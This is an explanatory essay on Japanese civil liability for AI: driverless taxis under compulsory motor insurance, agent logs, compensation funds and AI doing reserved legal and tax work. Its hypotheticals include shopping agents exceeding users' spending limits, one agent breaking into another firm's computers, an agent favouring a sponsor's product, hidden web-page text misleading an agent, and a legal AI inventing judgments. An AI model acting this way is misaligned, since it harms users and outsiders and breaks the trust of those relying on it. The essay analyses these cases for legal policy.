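Under Article 3 of the Act, a person who puts a car into operation for their own benefit must compensate anyone its operation injures or kills. Lawyers call the liable person the operator. To identify the operator, courts look at who controls the car's use and who benefits from it. This is normally the owner. For a driverless taxi, it is the taxi company.

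The victim only has to prove that the car's operation caused the injury. To escape liability, the operator must prove that it and any driver took proper care, that the victim or somebody else was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction.

For a driverless car, the last point is probably the hardest to prove. If the software failed to recognise a pedestrian, the taxi company can hardly show that the car worked properly. If no engineer can explain why the car didn't brake, the company hasn't met its burden of proof and must pay. Under ordinary tort law, the same uncertainty would count against the victim.

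The Act covers only death and injury. If the taxi hits a cyclist and crushes the bicycle, the cyclist can claim under the Act for a broken arm but has to prove negligence to be compensated for the bicycle.

Almost every car must be insured so that victims can be compensated even if the operator has no money. Owners show the insurance certificate when they register the car and at its regular inspections. The compulsory insurance pays up to 30 million yen for a death, 40 million for the most severe disabilities and 1.2 million for other injuries. Many owners buy voluntary insurance to cover amounts above these limits. The government also runs a scheme for victims of hit-and-run drivers and uninsured cars.

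### One broken leg

Suppose a driverless taxi turns left and hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing. She breaks a leg and eventually recovers. Her treatment, missed wages and pain come to 5 million yen.

While she is in hospital, she can ask the taxi company's compulsory insurer for an advance of up to 400,000 yen, even if nobody has accepted liability. She can then claim directly from that insurer, up to 1.2 million yen including the advance. The taxi company owes the other 3.8 million yen, which its voluntary insurer pays.

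If she crossed against a red light, a court might put 40% of the blame on her and reduce the total to 3 million yen. The compulsory insurer would still pay its full 1.2 million, because it makes deductions only when the victim is at least 70% at fault. METI notes that scholars have also discussed victims who act expecting an automated car to brake. This could become a common argument if people learn that driverless cars nearly always stop for them.

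The cause of the accident matters only at this stage. The insurers take over the taxi company's right to recover money from anyone else responsible, such as the car's maker. They can use the Product Liability Act because the software is part of the car, but they have to prove a defect. Suppose they find that a recent update stopped the car from recognising people under umbrellas. The maker replies that it had told taxi companies not to use the cars in heavy rain. The two sides agree that the maker will pay the insurers 3.5 million yen, which is 70% of the 5 million. The woman already has her money and takes no part in this dispute.

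If the insurers can't prove a defect, they bear the loss and recover it from car owners through higher premiums. In 2018 a transport ministry study group recommended keeping operator liability for cars up to Level 4, the level at which a car drives itself without human help but only in certain conditions. It also wanted insurers to be able to recover money from makers more easily. It had considered making carmakers contribute to the premiums in advance, or making them liable to victims directly. Keeping the existing system was sensible for victims, because it already pays them. But a maker that rarely has to reimburse an insurer has less reason to improve its software.

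Insurers have an advantage over a single victim because they can base a claim on many crashes. METI cites an example from the American legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, in which cars crash three times in every 10,000 trips and one of those three crashes is due to a design defect in the operating system. No victim can show that a sound system would have prevented their own crash. But an insurer that has paid for 300 such crashes can argue that about 100 were avoidable, without knowing which ones, and ask the maker for a third of what it paid. A court would probably want proof for each crash, so this approach would work better as a standing agreement between insurers and makers.

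### What the government is changing

The government wants 10,000 automated buses, taxis and trucks in service by fiscal 2030. Yasushi Kaneko, the transport minister, repeated this target on 7 July 2026 at a meeting of the digital reform council, which the present council later replaced. According to the minutes, 内閣官房's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第14回） 議事録等* (2026), the ministry had adopted a package of measures on 8 June that included a system for investigating the causes of accidents. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, closed the meeting by asking ministers to set up this system early and prepare the necessary legislation quickly.

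On 19 November the transport ministry published draft safety standards for vehicles with no driver's seat and invited comments until 19 December. The draft creates a category for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 kilometres an hour without their automated driving system, and divides it by whether the vehicles carry people (日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分* (2026)).

The regulatory reform council, which advises the prime minister, took up the subject on 27 November. It assigned automated driving and other new forms of transport to a ten-member sub-group and put purchases by AI agents on another group's agenda, as 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始* (2026) reports. The council aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, a month before the liability panel. Satoru Komiya, chairman of the insurance group Tokio Marine Holdings, is the only one of the council's 17 members who is not in a working group.

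Prime Minister Takaichi asked the council to prioritize measures that put the growth strategy into practice, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. When the government invited the public to report obstacles to using AI, 74 of the 274 submissions concerned the lack of a standard for using AI lawfully, and only 5 concerned outright bans. One request was for clearer interpretation of the laws that apply to purchases by agents.

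None of these measures would change who pays the woman with the broken leg. A draft traffic law in China, which the legislature began to examine in August 2026, comes closer to addressing the insurers' problem. It would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car is in automated mode. A company that says the automated system had nothing to do with a violation would have to prove it (新京报's *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (2026)). The draft would also extend compulsory insurance to automated cars and let the police obtain their data after an accident. The rule on proof covers penalties, not compensation, but Japan could adopt a similar one for insurers' claims against makers.

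### Investigating accidents

On 27 February 2026, a shuttle bus belonging to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government hit the kerb of a median strip near Shin-Kiba station. The bus had automated driving functions and was running at Level 2, where a human driver supervises throughout. The driver and two passengers were unhurt. The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb* reports that the city could not say whether the bus had been in automated or manual mode. The city put ordinary buses on the route and postponed a trial of other buses with the same type of system.

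An injured passenger could have claimed from the operator whether the bus was in manual or automated mode. But the city needed to know the mode before it could decide whether to retrain a driver or correct the software. Japan's vehicle standards require approved automated driving systems at Level 3 and above to record when they are active. The Tokyo accident is a good reason to extend that duty to buses that use similar software at Level 2.

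The Japan Transport Safety Board investigates air, rail and sea accidents to prevent repeats, and does not decide who should pay or go to prison. The government is now working out how the Board could also investigate accidents involving automated vehicles. Joji Shishido, who now chairs the liability panel, told the July meeting that other fields should use the results of this work, according to the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房).

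An investigation of this kind has clear advantages over a lawsuit, because investigators can compare accidents at several companies and one report can help every victim of the same fault. But engineers may say little if they fear that a prosecutor or a claimant's lawyer will learn what they said. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the technical findings for anyone to use in court and keep the interviews confidential.

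No public body could investigate every unwanted purchase by an AI agent, such as a pair of earphones, but it could investigate a fault that affects many users. Suppose an update makes a provider's agents ignore spending limits overnight, and they overspend by 30,000 yen for each of 3,000 users. A single inquiry could find the cause of all 90 million yen in overspending. For this to work, providers would have to report a fault once a certain number of users had complained about it.

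### Proving the cause in court

Most people harmed by AI have no equivalent of the 1955 Act. They must prove negligence or a defect, and that it caused their loss. The final chapter of METI's guidance discusses how they can prove this when the companies hold most of the evidence.

A victim can sometimes prove negligence without knowing how a model works. For example, a test report may show that the developer knew about a fault and did nothing. Causation is harder to prove. In a hand-written program, an expert can often trace an error to a particular line. A large AI model calculates its answer from billions of numbers, and usually nobody can tell which ones produced an error. The model may also give a different answer when run again.

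A victim can combine statistics with the facts of the case to reach the high degree of probability that courts require. In 1969 the Supreme Court found that X-ray treatment had caused a patient's skin cancer. It considered statistics linking radiation to cancer in general, the timing and amount of the patient's radiation, and the fact that the cancer had appeared only where the X-rays had struck.

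The buyer of the 50,000-yen earphones could argue in the same way. Suppose tests show that the agent often ignores limits typed in full-width digits, the wide numerals common in Japanese text, but hardly ever ignores limits typed in ordinary digits. If the buyer typed the limit in full-width digits, both the test results and the facts of the purchase suggest that the digits caused the error.

Courts can also infer negligence when the exact mistake is unknown. In a 1957 Supreme Court case, a patient had developed an abscess after an injection because either the fluid was bad or the doctor had not sterilised the syringe properly. The court did not have to choose, because the doctor was negligent either way. This reasoning works for AI only if one company was responsible for every possible cause. If the fault could lie with either a shopping agent's provider or the separate developer of its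 ordering function, the user would not know which to blame. A contract claim against the provider avoids this problem, because the provider owes the user a working service regardless of who built the parts.

In 1994 the Gifu District Court went further in a lawsuit over a barrage across the mouth of the Nagara River. The defendant held the information about the barrage's safety, so the court required it to show first, with evidence, that the barrage was safe. If courts treated AI companies this way, victims would no longer have to find the fault before seeing the company's test results.

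METI describes all these inferences as exceptions, but thinks courts could consider them in AI cases when there is a special reason, such as serious harm to life or health, a breach of a specific duty or a high degree of uncertainty. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system could therefore ask for such an inference with some confidence, but a shopper who lost 30,000 yen probably could not.

As with the warehouse robot, an accident alone may not show a defect. METI cites the legal scholar Tomotaka Fujita, who pointed out that an automated driving system cannot prevent every accident, so anyone suing the maker may have to prove that the system should have prevented the accident in question.

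A court order to produce documents is most effective against a company that is a party to the lawsuit. If that company disobeys and other proof would be extremely difficult, the court can accept as true both the claimant's account of the documents and the fact the claimant wanted to prove with them. A company outside the lawsuit faces only a fine of up to 200,000 yen, which a large developer might prefer to pay rather than hand over its records. This is a serious gap for someone who sues the provider of an agent but needs the developer's records. The panel could recommend that providers secure access to these records in their contracts with developers.

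The developer may also be abroad. A Japanese court can normally hear a tort claim against a foreign company if the harm occurred in Japan, or if the claim concerns business the company does there. METI treats offering a service in Japanese as important evidence of doing business in Japan. But enforcing a judgment abroad may be slow and expensive. METI suggests arbitration or mediation by people who understand AI, which would suit small claims if it were cheap enough.

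### What an agent's log should contain

The panel's agenda includes identity checks and logs. To be useful, the identity record should show which agent acted, which software version it used, who provided it, for whom it acted and the proof of its authority. The log should show what happened, and which entries are most useful depends on the dispute.

| Dispute | Most useful record | Who is likely to have it |
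|---|---|---|
| The agent spends 50,000 yen instead of 20,000 | The user's instruction, and the limit that reached the ordering function | The provider and the developer |
| A hotel booking stays in place | The cancellation message and the hotel's reply | The provider and the hotel |
| The agent chooses a sponsor's rice cooker | The products it compared, their prices and the commission on each | The provider |
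| Hidden text on a web page misleads the agent | A copy of the page as the agent received it | The provider, if it saved one |
| The user denies approving a purchase | The approval screen and the time of the user's tap | The provider |

Repeating the task under controlled conditions is better than having the agent write down its reasons. A language model's explanation is more generated text, and may not match what produced the choice.

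Suppose an expert gives the rice cooker request to the same model 1,000 times, with the same web pages and commission rates, and the model chooses the sponsor's cooker 700 times. In 1,000 runs without the commission rates, it chooses that cooker 480 times. The commission clearly affects the choice, but it probably explains only 220 of the 700 purchases, or about 31%, so a user who paid 4,000 yen too much cannot show that the commission was probably the reason for their own purchase.

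Even a complete log may therefore provide only a percentage. Some members of METI's study group would not rule out proportional compensation when statistics are the only evidence. If a court used that approach, the user would receive about 1,260 yen.

The expert can run this test only if someone has kept the old model. Developers often replace their models, so a duty to keep logs should come with a duty to preserve each version. One copy of each version would be enough for all its users.

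The provider is the obvious company to keep the log, but it is also the most likely defendant. It could send the user a copy after each purchase. It could also send an independent body a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the log. That body could then confirm that the log was unaltered without seeing what the user bought.

A full log would reveal a great deal about the user, including medicines, debts and presents for other people. Leaking it could harm the user more than an unwanted purchase would. Providers should therefore keep the basic record of the order for several years, but delete the conversation and saved web pages much sooner unless the user complains.

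Users can already get some of this information without suing. Japan's privacy law lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, though the company can refuse if disclosure would seriously disrupt its business. The request should normally cover the user's instructions and orders, but it might not cover the ranking of the rice cookers, which the provider may regard as a trade secret.

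If the provider resists a court order on that ground, a neutral expert could often avoid the conflict by running the test privately and giving the parties only the results. The user would learn how much the commission rates affected the ranking without seeing the formula.

### Would compulsory insurance work for agents?

Compulsory motor insurance depends on arrangements that do not exist for shopping agents. A car has a number plate, and its owner must prove it is insured. Police reports and insurance claims show how often cars injure people, so insurers can calculate a premium. But a person can create an agent in seconds, run several at once and delete them the same day. Nobody knows how often agents make costly mistakes, partly because users who lose small amounts rarely complain.

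The motor law would also protect the wrong person in the earphone case. The user, who controls the agent and benefits from its purchases, most resembles the operator of a car. Operators must compensate other people, and their compulsory insurance generally does not cover their own injuries. If Japan copied the system directly, the insurance might pay the shop but leave the user with the loss.

It would better suit agents that harm outsiders. Suppose a company's agent breaks into another firm's computers while trying to complete a task. Like a pedestrian hit by a car, the second firm has no contract with anyone involved. Under this approach, the company that ran the agent would be liable unless it could prove that it was not responsible, so the victim would know whom to sue.

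For unwanted purchases, the law on stolen and forged bank cards is a better model. To make payments, an AI agent needs a bank, a card company or another payment business. The government already regulates these businesses, and they know how many payments they handle. The law could give the agent's provider, or the payment company working with it, a month to refund any amount above the user's recorded limit. Whichever business paid the refund could then recover the money from whoever caused the error. Some users would blame the agent for purchases they regretted, but software could detect most false claims by comparing the price with the limit in the log.

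### Voluntary insurance

In 2024, the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa began offering insurance for businesses that use generative AI. Kenji Tsukagoshi's *｢AI暴走｣で起きた損害は誰が払うのか？* (2026) says insurers are hurrying to respond to the new risks of autonomous AI, but warns of gaps in cyber insurance. It mentions unauthorised AI charges that nearly cost about 7 million yen in one day. A policy written for hacking and data leaks may not cover a loss that an agent causes without any attacker.

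When a company buys insurance voluntarily, it also protects itself first. Some policies pay for its own investigation and legal advice. Liability insurance pays for harm to others, but normally only once the company is liable, so the victim still has to prove the case. A victim who succeeds has first claim on the insurance money, which helps if the company is insolvent.

Insurers could still make agents safer by charging less to cover those with enforced spending limits and reliable logs. Their main difficulty is that many agents may use the same model. Most car accidents happen independently, but one faulty update could make 100,000 agents overspend by 30,000 yen each in one night, a total of 3 billion yen. Insurers will probably limit what they pay for such an event, which is when users most need the money.

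### A compensation fund

At the July meeting, the lawyer Takane Hori asked the government to consider a safety net for AI that replaces human judgement. Hori argued that society first has to agree on which risks it will accept. A compensation fund could provide this safety net when nobody is at fault or the responsible company has disappeared.

Japan already has funds like this in medicine. Since 1980, drug companies have funded relief payments to patients who suffer serious side effects from medicines they used properly. Another scheme, begun in 2009, pays 30 million yen in certain cases of cerebral palsy linked to childbirth, without requiring the family to prove negligence. It also investigates the cause of each case and publishes lessons for other hospitals.

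Both schemes cover fairly specific kinds of harm that doctors can assess. A fund for physical injuries caused by AI systems, or for payments above a recorded limit, would be much easier to run than one for everyone who was unhappy with an AI system.

The cost need not be high. If agents made 100 million purchases a year, one in 10,000 exceeded the user's limit, and the average loss was 15,000 yen, the fund would pay out 150 million yen a year. A charge of 1.5 yen per purchase would cover this, excluding administrative costs.

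A flat charge would be unfair to careful providers, however. If two providers each handle half the purchases, each pays 75 million yen, even if one causes 9,000 of the 10,000 errors and the other causes losses of only 15 million yen. The fund should therefore be able to recover money from a provider whose agents exceed their limits unusually often, just as a motor insurer can claim from the maker of a defective car.

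## AI that does the work of lawyers and tax accountants

A compensation fund pays victims when nobody else will, whereas a licence establishes who is responsible for the work before it begins. A client who loses money through a lawyer's carelessness knows whom to sue, and judges know what care to expect of an ordinary lawyer.

The panel's other subject is how much of this reserved work AI should be allowed to do. If an AI service does it for the public with no professional involved, there may be nobody who bears the liability a professional would have had. The panel planned to settle its position on reserved work months before its report on liability, so it may decide what AI can do before it decides who is liable for the mistakes.

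### Seven kinds of work and two kinds of user

According to 日本時事新聞, the secretariat's paper for the first meeting divides reserved work into seven kinds: preparing documents, judging and evaluating, certifying and auditing, advising and guiding, representing and mediating, managing and supervising, and physical work. The last two need cameras, robots or other equipment. AI on an ordinary screen could help with the other five, or take them over, by combining writing, analysis and conversation.

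One job often includes several of these. A tax accountant prepares a return, judges whether a tax relief applies, advises the client and deals with the tax office for them. The secretariat accepted that AI might replace people in such work, but warned that "easy substitution" was unacceptable because the restrictions protect people's lives and property and their trust in institutions.

The paper then considers who uses the AI and what its makers designed it to do.

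| Type of AI | A qualified person uses it | A member of the public uses it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Usually no problem, and welcome if it only assists | May break the rules if it offers functions that in effect replace reserved work |
| AI specialised in reserved work | Usually no problem, and welcome if it only assists | Likely to break the rules if replacing reserved work is the core of the service |
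| AI that assists with or replaces work on site | Rules that require a full-time person on site may need review, and robots must be safe | Probably rare at present |

The same software can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who uses or sells it. A tax accountant may let an AI draft a return, because the accountant still checks the return and answers to the client. An unlicensed company takes a serious risk if it sells that AI to the public as a replacement for a tax accountant. The tax example comes from 日本時事新聞, and the secretariat reached no conclusion about any particular profession.

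### When typing a question counts as the provider's act

The secretariat did not consider it a complete answer for a provider to say that it gives no advice because it only supplies software and the user types the questions. The secretariat started from a guideline on article 72 of the Attorney Act that the Ministry of Justice (法務省) published on 21 August 2026. That article bars anyone except lawyers and their firms from handling other people's legal matters as a paid business. Breaking it is a crime, so the courts ultimately decide what it means.

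The ministry took its reasoning from a 2014 Supreme Court decision about a website that supplied obscene videos. Customers received a video only if they clicked to download it, so the court had to decide whether the operators had distributed anything. It held that they had, because they had set up the site to send files automatically and the customer's click only triggered the transfer they intended. In the same way, if a provider builds a service to give legal advice whenever somebody types a question, the typing is only the trigger, and the advice can count as the provider's own act.

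The comparison is imperfect because the videos were already on the server, whereas an AI's advice depends on what the user asks. The ministry deals with this by asking what use the provider planned for, so the provider is not responsible for every use people find for the AI.

This reasoning concerns a criminal offence and does not make the provider liable for a client's loss. But if advice counts as the provider's own act under article 72, the provider would struggle to argue in a civil case that it was entirely the user's. The reasoning also does not conflict with the UN model law, which normally treats a shopping agent's order as the user's act. The agent sends the order to a shop on the user's behalf, while a legal service gives its advice to the user.

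### Contract review and court complaints

The ministry's test for a business service is whether the provider designed it for matters in dispute, including disputes that have not yet arisen but are almost certain to. The inclusion of future disputes comes from a 2010 Supreme Court case in which a building's owner hired people without a lawyer's licence to persuade tenants to leave in the middle of their leases. The tenants did not want to leave, so a dispute was almost certain.

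Suppose a company uses an AI tool to review a draft contract with a cleaning firm. The tool flags the company's unlimited liability for damages and suggests a cap. The parties are not in dispute. The ministry's summary of the guideline lists document review, legal research, staff training and help with shareholders' meetings among the services that generally do not break article 72. The provider must not have aimed the tool at disputes or given it special features for them, and must take precautions against misuse, such as clear warnings and referrals to a lawyer.

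Six months later the cleaners flood the office and refuse to pay for the damage. The company may use AI to investigate what happened and decide its position. But a service designed to write the court complaint, or a settlement agreement with the cleaners, probably breaks article 72 if no lawyer is involved. Adding warnings would not change this, because the ministry treats them as a supplement to a neutral design.

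The company might instead type "write a complaint" into the contract tool's ordinary chat box. This alone does not put the provider in breach. The ministry relied on a 2011 Supreme Court decision that the developer of file-sharing software was not guilty of helping users to infringe copyright merely because some of them might do so. The provider is at risk if it knows that a particular customer keeps using the tool for disputes, or that more than an exceptional few customers probably will, and continues to provide the tool without doing anything about it.

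Providers have no duty to actively monitor their users. This protects customers' privacy, but it also gives a provider a reason not to read its logs, since knowing what they contain creates the legal risk. For the liability side of the panel's work, providers need to study their logs so that they can find faults before more people are harmed.

A provider can also build the limit into the software. In July 2025 a company asked the government to confirm that its planned service for answering employment law questions was lawful. According to the published summary of the request, the AI would draw on articles by lawyers and refuse to answer if a question seemed to concern a specific, real case or a suspected offence. This keeps the service away from disputes, but it also means that people with an actual problem get no answer.

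The same AI may draft the complaint if a lawyer, including one employed by the company that is suing, checks the output and corrects it where necessary. The ministry cares more about whether a lawyer takes responsibility for the text than about what the software writes.

### A lawyer who trusts invented judgments

METI's guidance on civil liability includes a case in which a lawyer relies on an AI's answer without checking it. The lawyer enters a client's documents into a legal research service, which combines another company's language model with its own database of laws and judgments. According to METI's August 2025 version of the case, the AI cites several judgments in the client's favour and concludes that the claim will probably succeed. This matches the lawyer's own view, so the lawyer does not consider a settlement. The cited judgments turn out to be invented, and most of the real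 ones go against the client. The court dismisses the whole claim.

METI classes this AI as assistive, partly because of article 72, so the lawyer owes the client the same care as a lawyer who doesn't use it. An ordinary lawyer would have checked that such important judgments existed, so METI thinks this lawyer is very unlikely to escape liability.

Suppose the client spent 1.5 million yen on the lawsuit and might have received 2 million in a settlement. The client can claim the wasted costs by showing that proper advice would have prevented the lawsuit. The lost settlement is harder to prove, because the client must also show that the other side would have paid.

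As with other assistive AI, the companies behind it are rarely liable to the client if they explained its limits. METI's 2025 paper gave two examples in which one of them might share the loss:

- The research service's database contains nothing on a certain field of law, so its answers there are often wrong. The provider advertises high accuracy and does not mention the gap.
- The language model has a hidden weakness. If another company trains it too heavily on one field, it starts to apply that field's reasoning elsewhere and invent information. The model's developer does not warn the research service, which trains it in exactly this way.

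In the second example, the developer may still avoid liability if any competent AI company would have found the weakness. The research service should then have dealt with it or warned the lawyer. In the first example, the search log would be useful evidence because it could show that the database search had returned no matching document when the AI wrote its answer.

If a court held the research service 20% responsible, the lawyer could pay the client 1.5 million yen and then claim 300,000 yen from the service. The lawyer's contract with the service may prevent that claim. When METI's study group discussed the AI that plans delivery routes, a member noted that such contracts often limit the supplier's liability to intentional harm and gross negligence. That limit does not bind the client, but METI expects clients to sue only their lawyer, because they can't see what the companies told each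 other. This is fairly good for victims, who have one obvious defendant and do not need to understand the AI.

### A tax return with no tax accountant

Suppose an office worker sells an inherited flat and pays for an app that prepares tax returns. The AI applies a tax relief that the sale does not qualify for, so the worker underpays by 300,000 yen. The tax office notices two years later.

The worker has to pay the missing 300,000 yen plus interest and, normally, a 10% penalty. The tax was due anyway, so the loss is the 30,000-yen penalty and most of the interest. If the AI had overlooked a tax relief instead, the worker would have five years to ask for the overpaid tax back, though the law allows some choices only in the original return.

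A tax accountant's client could claim such losses from the accountant, but the app's user has to rely on the contract with the provider. Neither ministry's guidance covers this in much detail. The Ministry of Justice wrote its guideline for services to businesses and noted that consumer services may need separate consideration. METI's guidance doesn't cover the worker's loss or the earphone buyer's.

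The precautions in the Ministry of Justice's guideline could even weaken the worker's claim. The guideline recommends telling business users that the AI's answers are only reference information and do not replace a professional's judgement. If the tax app did the same, the provider could use that wording to argue that it was not doing a tax accountant's work and that it never promised a correct return. The ban on complete exclusions of liability would not apply, because the wording does not exclude any liability. The panel could recommend guidance saying that this wording should count for little when the app's main function is to produce a return ready to file.

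The worker would not necessarily be better off if the app broke the licensing rules. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a contract for legal work in breach of article 72 was void. If courts treated the tax app's contract the same way, the worker might recover the fee but could no longer sue for breach of contract. The worker could still sue for negligence, and the fairest standard would be the care of an ordinary tax accountant, because the provider chose to offer a tax accountant's work.

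The dispute test does not suit tax work either, because only tax accountants may prepare another person's return, even if nothing is in dispute and the service is free. People may prepare their own returns, and software has long helped them with the arithmetic. For tax, it would be more useful to draw the line between software that calculates from the user's choices and AI that decides which reliefs apply.

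### The case for opening the work to AI

On 28 October the Japan Innovation Party asked the government to use the article 72 guideline as a model for other professions by the end of the year. These included tax accountants, patent attorneys, labour and social security attorneys, and two kinds of scrivener, who prepare documents for registries and government offices. The panel's secretariat attached the request to its paper.

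Companies want clear limits because uncertainty can stop them from offering services that are probably lawful. According to 日本時事新聞, 42 of the 274 public submissions about obstacles to AI described this kind of caution. One submitter asked what patent attorney law allows. An earlier request, in a 2026 paper from the government's regulatory reform hotline, was for the Ministry of Justice to name more kinds of corporate legal work that AI may do. The proposed conditions included making the company that uses the output responsible for it. That is reasonable for a company with a legal department, but it would leave the office worker to bear the loss.

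Reformers have an even better argument when they point to people who would never hire a professional. The buyer of the 50,000-yen earphones might be 15,000 yen out of pocket, far too little to justify a lawyer's fee. A cheap AI that drafted a small claim could make the provider's liability worth enforcing. Yet article 72 makes it risky to offer a service designed to do this.

The draft reform principles also favour wider use of AI, since they prefer technology that matches human accuracy and safety. Under them, users should know that AI is involved and be able to ask for a human response or a remedy, and people who cannot or do not want to use AI should still receive the services they need.

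The secretariat's paper says a city used satellite images and AI to check which crops farmers had planted, which took about 40 people instead of 300 and about 320 hours instead of 2,100. An official can check a doubtful result by visiting the field, but a taxpayer may have no such way to check an AI's legal judgement. Another reform in the paper would keep a professional involved. At least two doctors must currently read images from public health screening, and the government is considering allowing just one to do so, including when AI is used.

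### The case for keeping the reservation

The Supreme Court explained in 1971 that article 72 exists because people who have no qualification and face no professional discipline can harm others by handling their legal affairs as a business. 法務省's *弁護士法72条とAIリーガルテックサービス* (2026) quotes the passage. A provider of legal AI is in much the same position unless the law gives it comparable duties.

Lawyers can be disciplined for more than mistakes. They must keep clients' secrets and generally cannot advise both sides of a dispute, whereas an AI service may have both the landlord and the tenant as customers. The Ministry of Justice also recommends that a Japanese lawyer take a real part in designing any service that gives legal opinions. This should improve the answers, but that lawyer does not act for the individual user and normally has no duty to them to check a particular answer.

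The ministry pointed to false answers and bias in current AI, and feared that poor services could damage the legal system if many people used them. Kyoko Ishida, the Waseda law professor, told a government working group in January 2026 that legal AI could assist lawyers but not yet replace them. The technology is improving quickly, so her assessment is a weaker reason for a permanent restriction than the lack of anyone to answer for mistakes.

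The professional bodies for lawyers and tax accountants have an interest in keeping the work, but they also know how it goes wrong. The minutes of the January meeting list representatives of the business federation Keidanren, an association of legal AI companies and the Japan In-House Lawyers Association, but nobody representing the national federations of bar associations or tax accountants. In-house lawyers mostly buy these services, so they cannot stand in for lawyers who represent the public. The Ministry of Justice is planning a further expert group on rules for legal AI that would include judges, practising lawyers, engineers and consumer specialists.

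The test for opening reserved work to AI should cover compensation for mistakes as well as accuracy. Suppose tax accountants make a costly mistake in 2% of returns and an AI does so in 1%, and each mistake costs the taxpayer 100,000 yen. In 10,000 returns, the accountants' mistakes cost 20 million yen and the AI's cost 10 million. If the accountants compensate 80% of their clients' losses and the AI's provider pays nothing, the accountants' clients are left with 4 million yen of losses. The AI's users are left with 10 million, even though the AI makes half as many mistakes.

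The panel could avoid this by letting providers do more reserved work if they accept a professional's liability and insure against it. In this example, paying for every mistake would cost the provider 1,000 yen per return.
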